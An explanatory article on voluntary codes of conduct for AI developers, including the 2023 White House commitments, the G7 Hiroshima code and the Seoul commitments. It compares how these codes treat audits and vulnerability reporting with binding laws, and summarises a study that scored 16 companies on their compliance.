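# Codes of conduct for AI developers: what they say on audits and vulnerability reporting, and how they compare with binding rules

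## What codes of conduct, audits and vulnerability reports are

A code of conduct for AI developers is a written set of practices that companies building AI systems accept voluntarily. Breaching a code carries no legal penalty in itself. Governments and companies have written several codes since 2023. A typical one commits developers to test their models before release, allow some outside scrutiny and report what goes wrong. Companies that publicly accept a code are called its signatories. Most codes concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts as one. Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have passed laws that back or replace some of these promises.

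An independent audit is a check against stated criteria by a body that the developer does not control, and it ends in a stated conclusion. In a vulnerability report, someone tells a developer about a weakness in an AI system, or in the infrastructure around it, that an attacker could exploit. Auditing developed in finance, and vulnerability reporting in computer security. Both are harder to apply to AI, because developers change their models between audits and a model can harm people with no attacker involved.

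### Voluntary codes, codes of practice and binding rules

No authority is responsible for enforcing a purely voluntary code, such as the commitments the White House secured from leading AI companies in 2023. A company that breaks such a code risks embarrassment, and perhaps legal action under general laws against misleading customers.

A code of practice under European AI law is also voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding. The EU AI Act (2024), the European Union's general law on AI, imposes these duties on providers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign the code. Providers can show that they meet them by following the code, and those that don't sign must show it by other adequate means. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules on these models, should also ensure that signatories report regularly on what they have done.

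Such a code counts only as evidence. European law reserves a stronger effect, the "presumption of conformity", for formal technical standards. A company that meets such a standard counts as compliant until someone shows otherwise. The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Under the EU AI Act's *Article 95*, officials are also to encourage voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk class, the group of uses (such as hiring) that carries strict requirements. The makers of those other systems can then choose to meet some of the same requirements.

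A binding rule is a duty set by law, with an authority that can investigate and penalise a breach. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit for automated hiring tools. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) report in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that they have carried out audits under this requirement. A company cannot opt out of a binding rule without leaving the market, though the law can be worded as loosely as any code and the authority may lack the staff to enforce it.

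A developer's voluntary commitments can become legally binding without any change to their text. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The framework is a voluntary promise until a law requires developers to publish one and follow it.

### The usual arguments about voluntary codes

Supporters of codes say they can be adopted and updated quickly, because a code needs only the agreement of the companies that sign it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) observes that codes also let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and pursue aims other than limiting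 their legal risk. The same commitments can apply in countries with very different legal systems.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a commentary from early 2025, argues that companies lose their reason to promise more than the minimum if authorities enforce voluntary commitments beyond the law as strictly as legal duties. Brundage and colleagues say that early norms on access and disclosure can shape what later, more formal oversight can realistically require.

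Critics usually object first to vague wording. One of the 2023 commitments, for example, was "empowering trust and safety teams", but the text doesn't specify what would count as doing so. Critics also object to the lack of monitoring and penalties. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may decline to sign, sign and do nothing, carry out only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify. The public may still believe that something has changed because the company signed. Even a company that intends to keep its promise can struggle if doing so depends on suppliers and rivals acting too, because voluntary measures are less likely to change whole markets.

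Signatories can also leave without penalty. One that finds a promise too expensive can drop it, while competitors that keep theirs still bear the expense. Brundage and colleagues see this risk in auditing in particular, because if only some developers submit to audits, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to the weakest developers.

### What makes a developer auditable

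Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check a developer's claims. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, how far people can understand the system's decisions. A system can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a developer might publish a great deal but have no logs for anyone to examine, or publish little but open its files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

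An invented example can show what an audit needs. A company called Larkfield sells a model that ranks job applicants. Among applicants with similar qualifications, the model shortlists 30% of those under 40 and 18% of those 40 or older. Larkfield tells its customers that the model treats age groups fairly.

No auditor can test that claim until someone writes down what "fairly" means. One usable criterion would be that every age group's shortlisting rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Larkfield's ratio is 18 divided by 30, or 0.6, so the model fails. Lam and colleagues ask for criteria like this, which let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion on evidence the auditor can obtain. They also want the criteria published, so that readers know what a pass means. Without a written criterion, Larkfield can answer any bad result by saying it had a different kind of fairness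 in mind.

Audit criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explores the last option, in which an outside reviewer assesses whether a frontier developer is following its own safety framework. The weakness of this approach is that a company can set its own criteria low. Brundage and colleagues write that there is still no detailed, universally accepted set of criteria for frontier models.

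An auditor also needs records to get the 30 and the 18. If Larkfield kept no log of which version of the model scored which applicants, an auditor can test today's version but can't establish anything about the people Larkfield turned down last year. Poor records are common. Verma and colleagues describe a fast-moving industry in which developers work on several projects at once and tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

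An auditor's access limits what the audit can find. An auditor who can use only Larkfield's public product can send in made-up CVs, but cannot see the variant that Larkfield tuned for its largest customer, which may be worse. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is right about the part examined but misleading about the company. Staff interviews also help, because a written release procedure does not prove that anyone followed it. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users. Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving more. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists information security risks, expense and reputational damage among the drawbacks of letting reviewers in, and suggests that practices from other industries can partly reduce them.

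Larkfield could hire a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of excessive self-certification. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor paid by the audited company if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, but Brundage and colleagues would rather move away from that arrangement before the field grows much further. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that specializes in auditing frontier developers might find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few of them.

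Finally, an audit's results need to be disclosed. If Larkfield may bury the report, employers and applicants know no more than before, and Larkfield has little outside pressure to fix the model. It could even commission several audits and release only the most favorable. Lam and colleagues report that most audits of algorithms are not published, often because of confidentiality agreements, and argue that this makes auditing "toothless". They also want audits to reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, rather than the open list of concerns that an ordinary risk assessment might produce. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

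An auditor who has all of this can run the tests, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or judge the quality of evidence from tests the company runs, which they call indirect verification. Direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification is cheaper at scale and spares auditors from judging their own tests. With either method, the finding may mislead once Larkfield updates the model, in some cases within days or weeks.

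Researchers use the word "audit" differently. Verma and colleagues use it for an investigation in which the news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. Lam and colleagues would not call an outside investigation an audit if the investigators had no formal access to the system, though they grant that such work can expose real flaws.

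### Three channels that share the name "reporting"

A flaw is any defect that can cause harm, including bias and unsafe behaviour. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. An incident is an event in which a system has caused harm or come close to it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "flaw" as the broadest term, covering problems whether or not they involve malicious intent or have caused harm so far. Larkfield's age gap is a flaw but hardly a vulnerability, since nobody has to attack the model to produce it.

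**An outsider can report a flaw to the developer.** For example, a researcher sends Larkfield's model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age, finds that the results differ, and writes to the company. Computer security has established practices for such reports. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports privately to those who can fix the problem and publishes after an agreed time. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. This promise matters because, as Brundage and colleagues note, terms of service meant to stop misuse can also deter honest testers.

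The researcher will probably have trouble with scope. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, and the bounty programmes they examined at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were for vulnerabilities, so a biased ranking fits badly into their forms. If Larkfield built its product on another company's model, the researcher may have to file a second report with that company, because recipients do not pass reports on by default.

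**From the developer to an authority.** An employer now uses the rankings, and older applicants lose interviews they would otherwise have had. The flaw has led to an incident, and Larkfield may have to notify an official body, depending on how the law defines a reportable incident. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", while the laws of California, New York and Illinois use "critical safety incident". A definition based on mass casualties would exclude Larkfield's shortlists, however many people they affected, but one that covered violations of fundamental rights might include them. Verma and colleagues list hiring systems among the AI Act's high-risk uses, but under the EU's 2026 amendment the core requirements for such systems apply only from 2 December 2027.

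**From the developer to the public.** Larkfield might also publish a system card, a document describing what a model can do, how the developer tested it and where it falls short. The card could include a warning that older applicants may receive lower scores in some settings, which would be useful to an employer choosing between products. But Larkfield picks the wording, and readers cannot check it. Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents of this kind seldom give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

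These channels are separate unless a code or a law connects them. Larkfield could thank the researcher and correct the model without notifying any authority or publishing anything, and still keep a promise to accept reports from outsiders.

### Six questions to put to any code or law

Two texts can both promise "reporting" or "audits" and have very different effects. The differences show up in the answers to these questions.

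1. **Whom does it bind?** It may be signatories only, every developer above some threshold, or the businesses that use the model. A rule for frontier developers would miss Larkfield, but a rule for employers could reach its product through its customers.
2. **What triggers the duty?** A release, a fixed date, an actual harm and the discovery of a flaw are all possible triggers. If only harm counts, Larkfield owes nothing on the day the researcher writes.
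3. **By when must the company act?** The starting point matters as much as the length of the deadline. A clock that starts when the company learns of an event favours a company that does not look.
4. **To whom must it report?** An authority may keep a report confidential, which can encourage candour but leaves applicants uninformed.
5. **What outside check is there?** This could be an audit with all the elements described above, an official's power to demand documents, or nothing beyond the company's own account.
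6. **What penalty follows a breach?** Fines vary widely, and for some breaches the only cost is bad publicity. It also matters what the penalty attaches to: a fine for failing to publish a document does not punish a company for publishing a poor one.

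## The White House commitments of 2023 and how 16 companies scored

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American standards institute ANSI, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Apple signed last, in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

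In 2025, Wang and colleagues tried to check all eight commitments for every signatory, and found that much of the text needed further definitions before it could be checked. Biden had called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

### The eight commitments

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

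1. carry out "internal and external red-teaming", in which people attack a system to find out how it fails;
2. share information with governments and other companies about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a model;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report "issues and vulnerabilities";
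5. develop watermarks or similar means of showing that a picture, video or recording came from AI;
6. publish reports on each major new model's abilities, limits and suitable uses;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination";
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The fourth commitment concerns vulnerability reporting. Companies promised "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses". The text gives unsafe behaviour as an example of a weakness, so the promise covers more than security holes. A company could also meet it by adding its AI systems to a bug bounty programme it already ran.

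Neither the July nor the September text mentions audits. The closest commitment is external red-teaming, for which companies promised to use "independent domain experts" when they release major new models. The testing was to give significant attention to weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. These experts can find serious problems, but their work is not an independent audit because the commitments set no criteria for the tests.

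In the commitments on red-teaming, public reporting and research, signatories promised to look for bias, discuss it in their reports and study it, but they did not promise that their models would meet any particular standard of fairness. In its September fact sheet, the White House wrote that companies would be "rolling out AI that mitigates" such dangers. The commitment itself is looser, because companies "commit generally" to several aims, including working to manage the risks of AI.

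### What the text leaves open

The largest gap is in the scope. Under the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one would have to surpass. On a plain reading, these commitments covered none of the models then on sale. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the time of each new release. If it means the time of release, the commitments would not cover a new model that is only the second most powerful in the world.

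The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced this test with a comparison to the signatory's own best model. That makes more sense for a company like Cohere, whose models might never lead the industry. But a cheaper model that millions of people use could still fall outside the scope because its developer already has a stronger one.

The September version also added qualifications. Signatories were to give attention to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to test and share information in ways consistent with privacy law, regulations and their contracts. These conditions are reasonable, but a company writes many of its own contracts and could cite one as a reason to withhold information.

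Other omissions matter more for an outside researcher who has found a flaw. The text sets no deadline for a reply, does not require companies to fix the flaw, and does not protect the researcher from being sued or banned. The White House told the public that a robust reporting mechanism would let people find and fix problems "quickly", but the companies had promised only an incentive to report them.

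The text does not specify how much red-teaming is enough or who counts as independent. The numbered commitment also does not require companies to finish red-teaming before release, although the White House described it that way in its fact sheet. Companies may leave evaluations of dangerous capabilities out of their public reports when they judge that publishing them would be irresponsible. No authority receives regular reports on any of the eight commitments.

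### How the study worked

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, each based on an excerpt from the text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, which required 480 decisions. A company received 1 point if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

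The researchers used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They began with model cards, technical reports, policies and similar documents. For each company and indicator, they then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the start of 2023, and read the sources it returned. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model.

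Two of the researchers independently scored every pair, with a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it sounds, since two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments and on how unevenly the companies document their work.

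To score the vaguer promises, the researchers had to define what counted as meeting them. For "empowering trust and safety teams", they looked for a named team and for signs that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google passed because its team carries out reviews before launch, and Inflection passed because it had authorised its team to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

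### The results

The table shows the scores from the study's full grid of decisions. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that works on the safety of the most capable models.

| Company | Signed | Forum member at end of 2024 | Overall score | Third-party reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% | 100% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% | 100% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% | 50% |
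| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% | 100% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% | 0% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50% | 0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% | 0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 47% | 0% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% | 0% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 40% | 0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 37% | 50% |
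| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% | 50% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% | 0% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% | 0% |

The average score differs between published versions of the study by Wang and colleagues. The abstract on the journal's website gives 52%. In the version of record, the abstract gives 54%, but the results give a mean of 53.3% and a median of 50%. The points in the grid add up to 256 out of 480, or 53.3%, so 53% is the figure to use.

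The score for protecting model weights has a similar problem. The abstract gives 17%, while the results section and the grid give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the grid but is listed in the text among 11 companies that scored zero. The lower figure is probably right, because the researchers also write that no company received full marks and that only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Correcting the grid would cut Palantir's overall score to 37%, the figure in the text, and leave the average at 53% after rounding.

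Among the other commitments, watermarking scored 92%, public reporting 64%, research on societal risks 55% and information sharing 53%. Red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges each scored 35%, and third-party reporting 34%.

The average score for public reporting hides large differences between kinds of information. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only seven earned the point for reporting on societal risks such as bias, five for safety evaluations, and five for the results of adversarial testing. Bias research has no indicator of its own, even though the heading of the commitment on societal risks mentions it. Wang and colleagues gave Adobe no point for its fairness research because they did not count it as AI safety research. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well companies kept their promises on bias.

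Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 37%. One company is too little evidence to tell whether signing date or Forum membership better explains the scores.

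Amazon, Anthropic and Google also each received two information-sharing points directly for belonging to the Forum, and the other members have the same two points. Without those indicators, the gap between members and non-members shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pattern is evidence of which companies sign early rather than of the effect of signing.

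### The score for third-party reporting

The commitment on vulnerability reporting has two indicators. One asks whether a company established bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, and the other whether it included AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI received both points. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta received one each, and the other eight companies received none. The average is:

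(3 × 100% + 5 × 50% + 8 × 0%) ÷ 16 = 34.4%

This probably understates compliance with the text. The commitment joins the two practices with "or", so either should be enough. Google did one of these by extending its existing programme to attacks specific to generative AI, but scored 50%. If either practice earns full marks, eight of the 16 companies complied and the average rises to 50%.

The same scores may overstate the quality of the companies' bounty programmes. Transformer's July 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, while those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI may have widened its programme before the study's cut-off in December. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked the companies' safety work,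 told Transformer that even a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies", because the commitment's wording is so vague.

Neither indicator measures how a company handles the reports it receives. A company could earn both points without fixing anything, while one that answered every report but paid no bounties would earn neither. Apple scored 0 with a bounty programme that covered the cloud system running its AI features but not the AI itself. Salesforce said its bug bounty met the commitment, but the researchers disagreed because the company had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

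### How far to trust the scores

A company that kept every promise but published nothing would score badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. But they argue that the companies made these promises in public, have spoken in favour of transparency, and control their scores through what they disclose. Most could probably disclose more without harming their business or security.

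The reply is weakest for model weights, because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. The researchers concede this but add that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. The reply is strong for bounties, because a bounty attracts few reports if people don't know about it. Invitation-only programmes are an exception, and Cohere received no points for one because it had published too little about it.

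The companies have less of an excuse on red-teaming than the researchers allow, because the first commitment includes a promise to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the public reports. A company that tested thoroughly but did not publish its procedures broke part of its commitment, at least for models the commitments covered.

Yes-or-no scoring also loses much of the detail. Apple described manual and automated red-teaming by staff and outsiders, but received no points because it had not shown which risks the work covered or that it amounted to a detailed programme. Cohere received the point for external red-teaming for taking part in one outside exercise. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, although Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. The researchers acknowledge that the method is reductive,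 but chose it because narrow questions leave less room for personal judgement. They released every score with its justification so that others could build finer scales.

Eight companies had no audio or image models, and the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking by default. Without those 32 points, the overall average falls to about 50%. Public reporting has seven indicators and third-party reporting has two, so a company's overall score depends much more on what it writes about its models than on how it treats outsiders who find flaws. Giving the eight commitments equal weight would bring the average to 49%.

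The study has no baseline. Several signatories already ran bug bounties, and the search went back to the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, so a point may reflect something a company was doing anyway. Apple, by contrast, had only five months between signing and the cut-off to act on its commitments. The researchers do not claim to have measured the effect of signing, which would require a comparison group, such as similar companies that never signed.

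Stein-Perlman concluded in Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. That sounds more favorable than the 53% score, but the two are compatible because Stein-Perlman judged whether conduct fell within loose wording, while Wang and colleagues asked for public proof under stricter definitions of their own. Both found little sign that most companies tested for every risk on the White House list. In the study, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for such testing.

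### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations, each based on a difficulty they met while scoring:

- **Commitments should be precise.** Each should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The details could go in an appendix, so that the main text stays readable.
- **Commitments should be targeted.** It makes little sense to ask a company that trains few models of its own to guard model weights. Governments could write separate promises for each company or for each role in the supply chain. A 2024 White House agreement on sexual abuse images did this, with different duties for Meta and Microsoft.
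- **The public should be able to verify them.** Signatories could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did under each commitment and what they would not have done otherwise.

The last proposal would help most with the missing evidence, and a little with the missing baseline. Companies would still be describing their own conduct, and the researchers had already rejected some of those descriptions. For example, Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave no credit for that, because the commitment was to share more than was already public.

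The study that scored the 16 companies praises a page on which Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and the actions it links to them, and suggests that other companies publish something similar. It adds that the page shows how Anthropic sees its own compliance but does not prove that Anthropic complied.

### The commitments since 2024

The scores are based on public documents as of the end of 2024, and companies have since changed both their models and their policies. Wang and colleagues note that Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but that nobody undid the commitments his administration had arranged with the companies.

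The arrangement is informal. The 2023 text did not require Anthropic to tell anyone when it removed the commitments from its website or when it later restored them. In November 2024 Anthropic listed them as the fourth of its eight sets of voluntary promises. By early March 2025 it had removed them, as the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that a separate pledge on sexual abuse images stayed up. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic had restored them to its list by late August 2025.

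A company can also change its practices without affecting a score of this kind. In November 2024 Anthropic described two private bounty programmes, one for model safety issues and one for security vulnerabilities. In July 2026 it mentioned bounties for security vulnerabilities and for weaknesses in its classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful content, and gave an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety issues. A researcher would want to know whether a flaw outside the filters still qualifies for payment. Both descriptions would probably earn full marks under the study's two indicators.

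In September 2026 six AI companies signed a new voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The 2023 commitments have no fixed end date. Companies said they intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. A company could argue that laws like SB 53 have replaced some of its earlier promises. The 2023 text does not specify whether a state law counts or who would decide.

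## The G7 code and the Seoul commitments: companies reporting on themselves

The White House commitments did not require companies to report on how they kept them, so the researchers who scored the 16 signatories had to search for the evidence themselves. Two later codes rely on companies to supply it. The G7 governments issued a code in October 2023, and since 2025 organisations have been able to file public reports on how they follow it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks. Neither code assigns anyone to check these reports or frameworks.

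### The G7 code

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, which the governments offered as voluntary guidance while they worked on more lasting rules.

The second action concerns vulnerabilities that come to light after release. Its language on bounties, contests and prizes comes from the White House commitments but is weaker. Companies at the White House committed to such incentives, while the G7 code only encourages organisations "to consider" them. The code goes further than the White House commitments in encouraging organisations to keep records of reported incidents, mitigate the vulnerabilities they identify and, where appropriate, open reporting channels to many kinds of people. Like the White House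 commitments, it sets no deadline for acting on a researcher's report and does not protect the researcher from a lawsuit.

The heading of the G7 code's fourth action refers to "reporting of incidents" among developers, governments, civil society and academics, but the details list evaluation reports, security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. These are worth sharing, but most are not incidents in the sense of harm that has happened or nearly happened. The G7 did not define an incident, set a deadline or name a body to receive reports.

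The third action, on public reporting, is more specific than either of these. Organisations should publish a transparency report for every significant new release that includes details of their safety evaluations, red-teaming results and an assessment of risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This covers more releases than the July 2023 White House text. But the G7 did not define "significant", and each organisation chooses its own tests.

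Four of the eleven actions mention bias. Organisations should consider it when they test, discuss it in their transparency reports, prioritise research on avoiding it, and manage their training data to reduce it. None of the four includes a measure of fairness. Larkfield, the invented company whose hiring model shortlisted older applicants at 0.6 times the rate of younger ones, could do all four without changing that figure.

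The G7 code does not use the word "audit". Its closest phrase is "independent external testing measures". The code also says developers should try to keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable, which would give an auditor some of the records they need.

Canada had gone further a month earlier. Under its *Voluntary Code of Conduct* for advanced generative AI systems (September 2023), developers of systems open to the public agree to use several lines of defence, including third-party audits before release. They also agree to assess and curate their training data for potential bias, test for biased output before release, and keep a database of incidents reported after release. The audit commitment is firmer than anything in the G7 code, because an outsider can at least ask a signatory who carried out its audit. But the Canadian government did not specify audit criteria or require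 companies to publish the results, so a signatory could probably satisfy the clause with a private review of almost any quality.

### Filing reports with the OECD

The G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find ways of monitoring how far organisations adopt the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the questionnaire covers risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests.

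The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, announcing them in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By the end of that year, 25 organisations had filed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the early filers, and Amazon followed in October. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version, designed partly for small and medium-sized businesses. By 19 November 2026 it listed 35 reports for that year, including ones from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea.

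Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both years, while Meta and xAI are absent from both lists, so the increase does not mean that more frontier developers are reporting. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations pledged to file under the new version, including Amazon and Mistral. By 19 November, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list, and Amazon and Mistral were not among those. The rest can still file because the OECD accepts reports all year, but they have probably missed the 1 September cut-off for its next analysis.

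A report can contain useful detail. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested its GPT-4o model and had access to successive versions for several months before release. It also names METR and Apollo, two organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour, and the American and British government institutes. For reports of flaws, it lists a disclosure policy, a bug bounty programme and a feedback form for unexpected model behaviour, which at least gives people somewhere to report a biased answer.

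The same report leaves out much of what an outside researcher would want to know. In its answers on reporting channels, OpenAI did not disclose how many flaws people had reported, how many it had fixed or how long the fixes took. It answered only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those of other organisations, to identify risks. Asked about harmful bias in its data, OpenAI described filters for hateful and violent material and for personal information, which don't show whether a model treats different groups equally. It said elsewhere that its metrics include performance differences between demographic groups, but it gave no figures.

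The OECD does not follow up on such answers. It states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. It analysed 20 of the first reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, and OECD (2025) announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence shows only that developers report taking such steps. Still, the questionnaire produces a dated public record in a common format, which the White House commitments never did, so a journalist or regulator can quote an answer back to a company whose conduct contradicts it.

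More specific questions can get more informative answers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveyed companies about their safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). When asked about notifying governments, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. (State laws now impose some duties of this kind, regardless of company policy.) The index also covers information sharing between developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum reported that they had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident it concerned.

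### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most of the large American developers signed, as did Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

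The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents. A company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduces it. It must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company must describe what it will do if one has. In the extreme, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below the threshold. Nothing in the White House or G7 texts is as demanding, since keeping this promise could mean giving up an entire model.

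The companies choose their own thresholds, though, and these differ widely. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's framework covers events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most companies use words rather than numbers to describe the capabilities that would trigger action. xAI has some numerical thresholds, but its framework does not link them to particular safeguards, and the company accepts that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh a bad test result.

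Larkfield's age bias would not meet any of these definitions of severe harm. For lesser flaws, signatories rely on a list of best practices similar to the White House commitments, including research on societal risks and incentives for outsiders to report "issues and vulnerabilities."

The clauses on outside scrutiny are weak. Signatories should publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should give fuller information to trusted bodies, such as their own governments. They must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy this clause by saying so.

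### How many signatories published a framework

Days after the Paris deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. That is a stricter test than whether a company published something on time. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories.

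METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a frontier safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Not counting IBM and Samsung, 10 of the original 16 signatories had produced the kind of document they promised.

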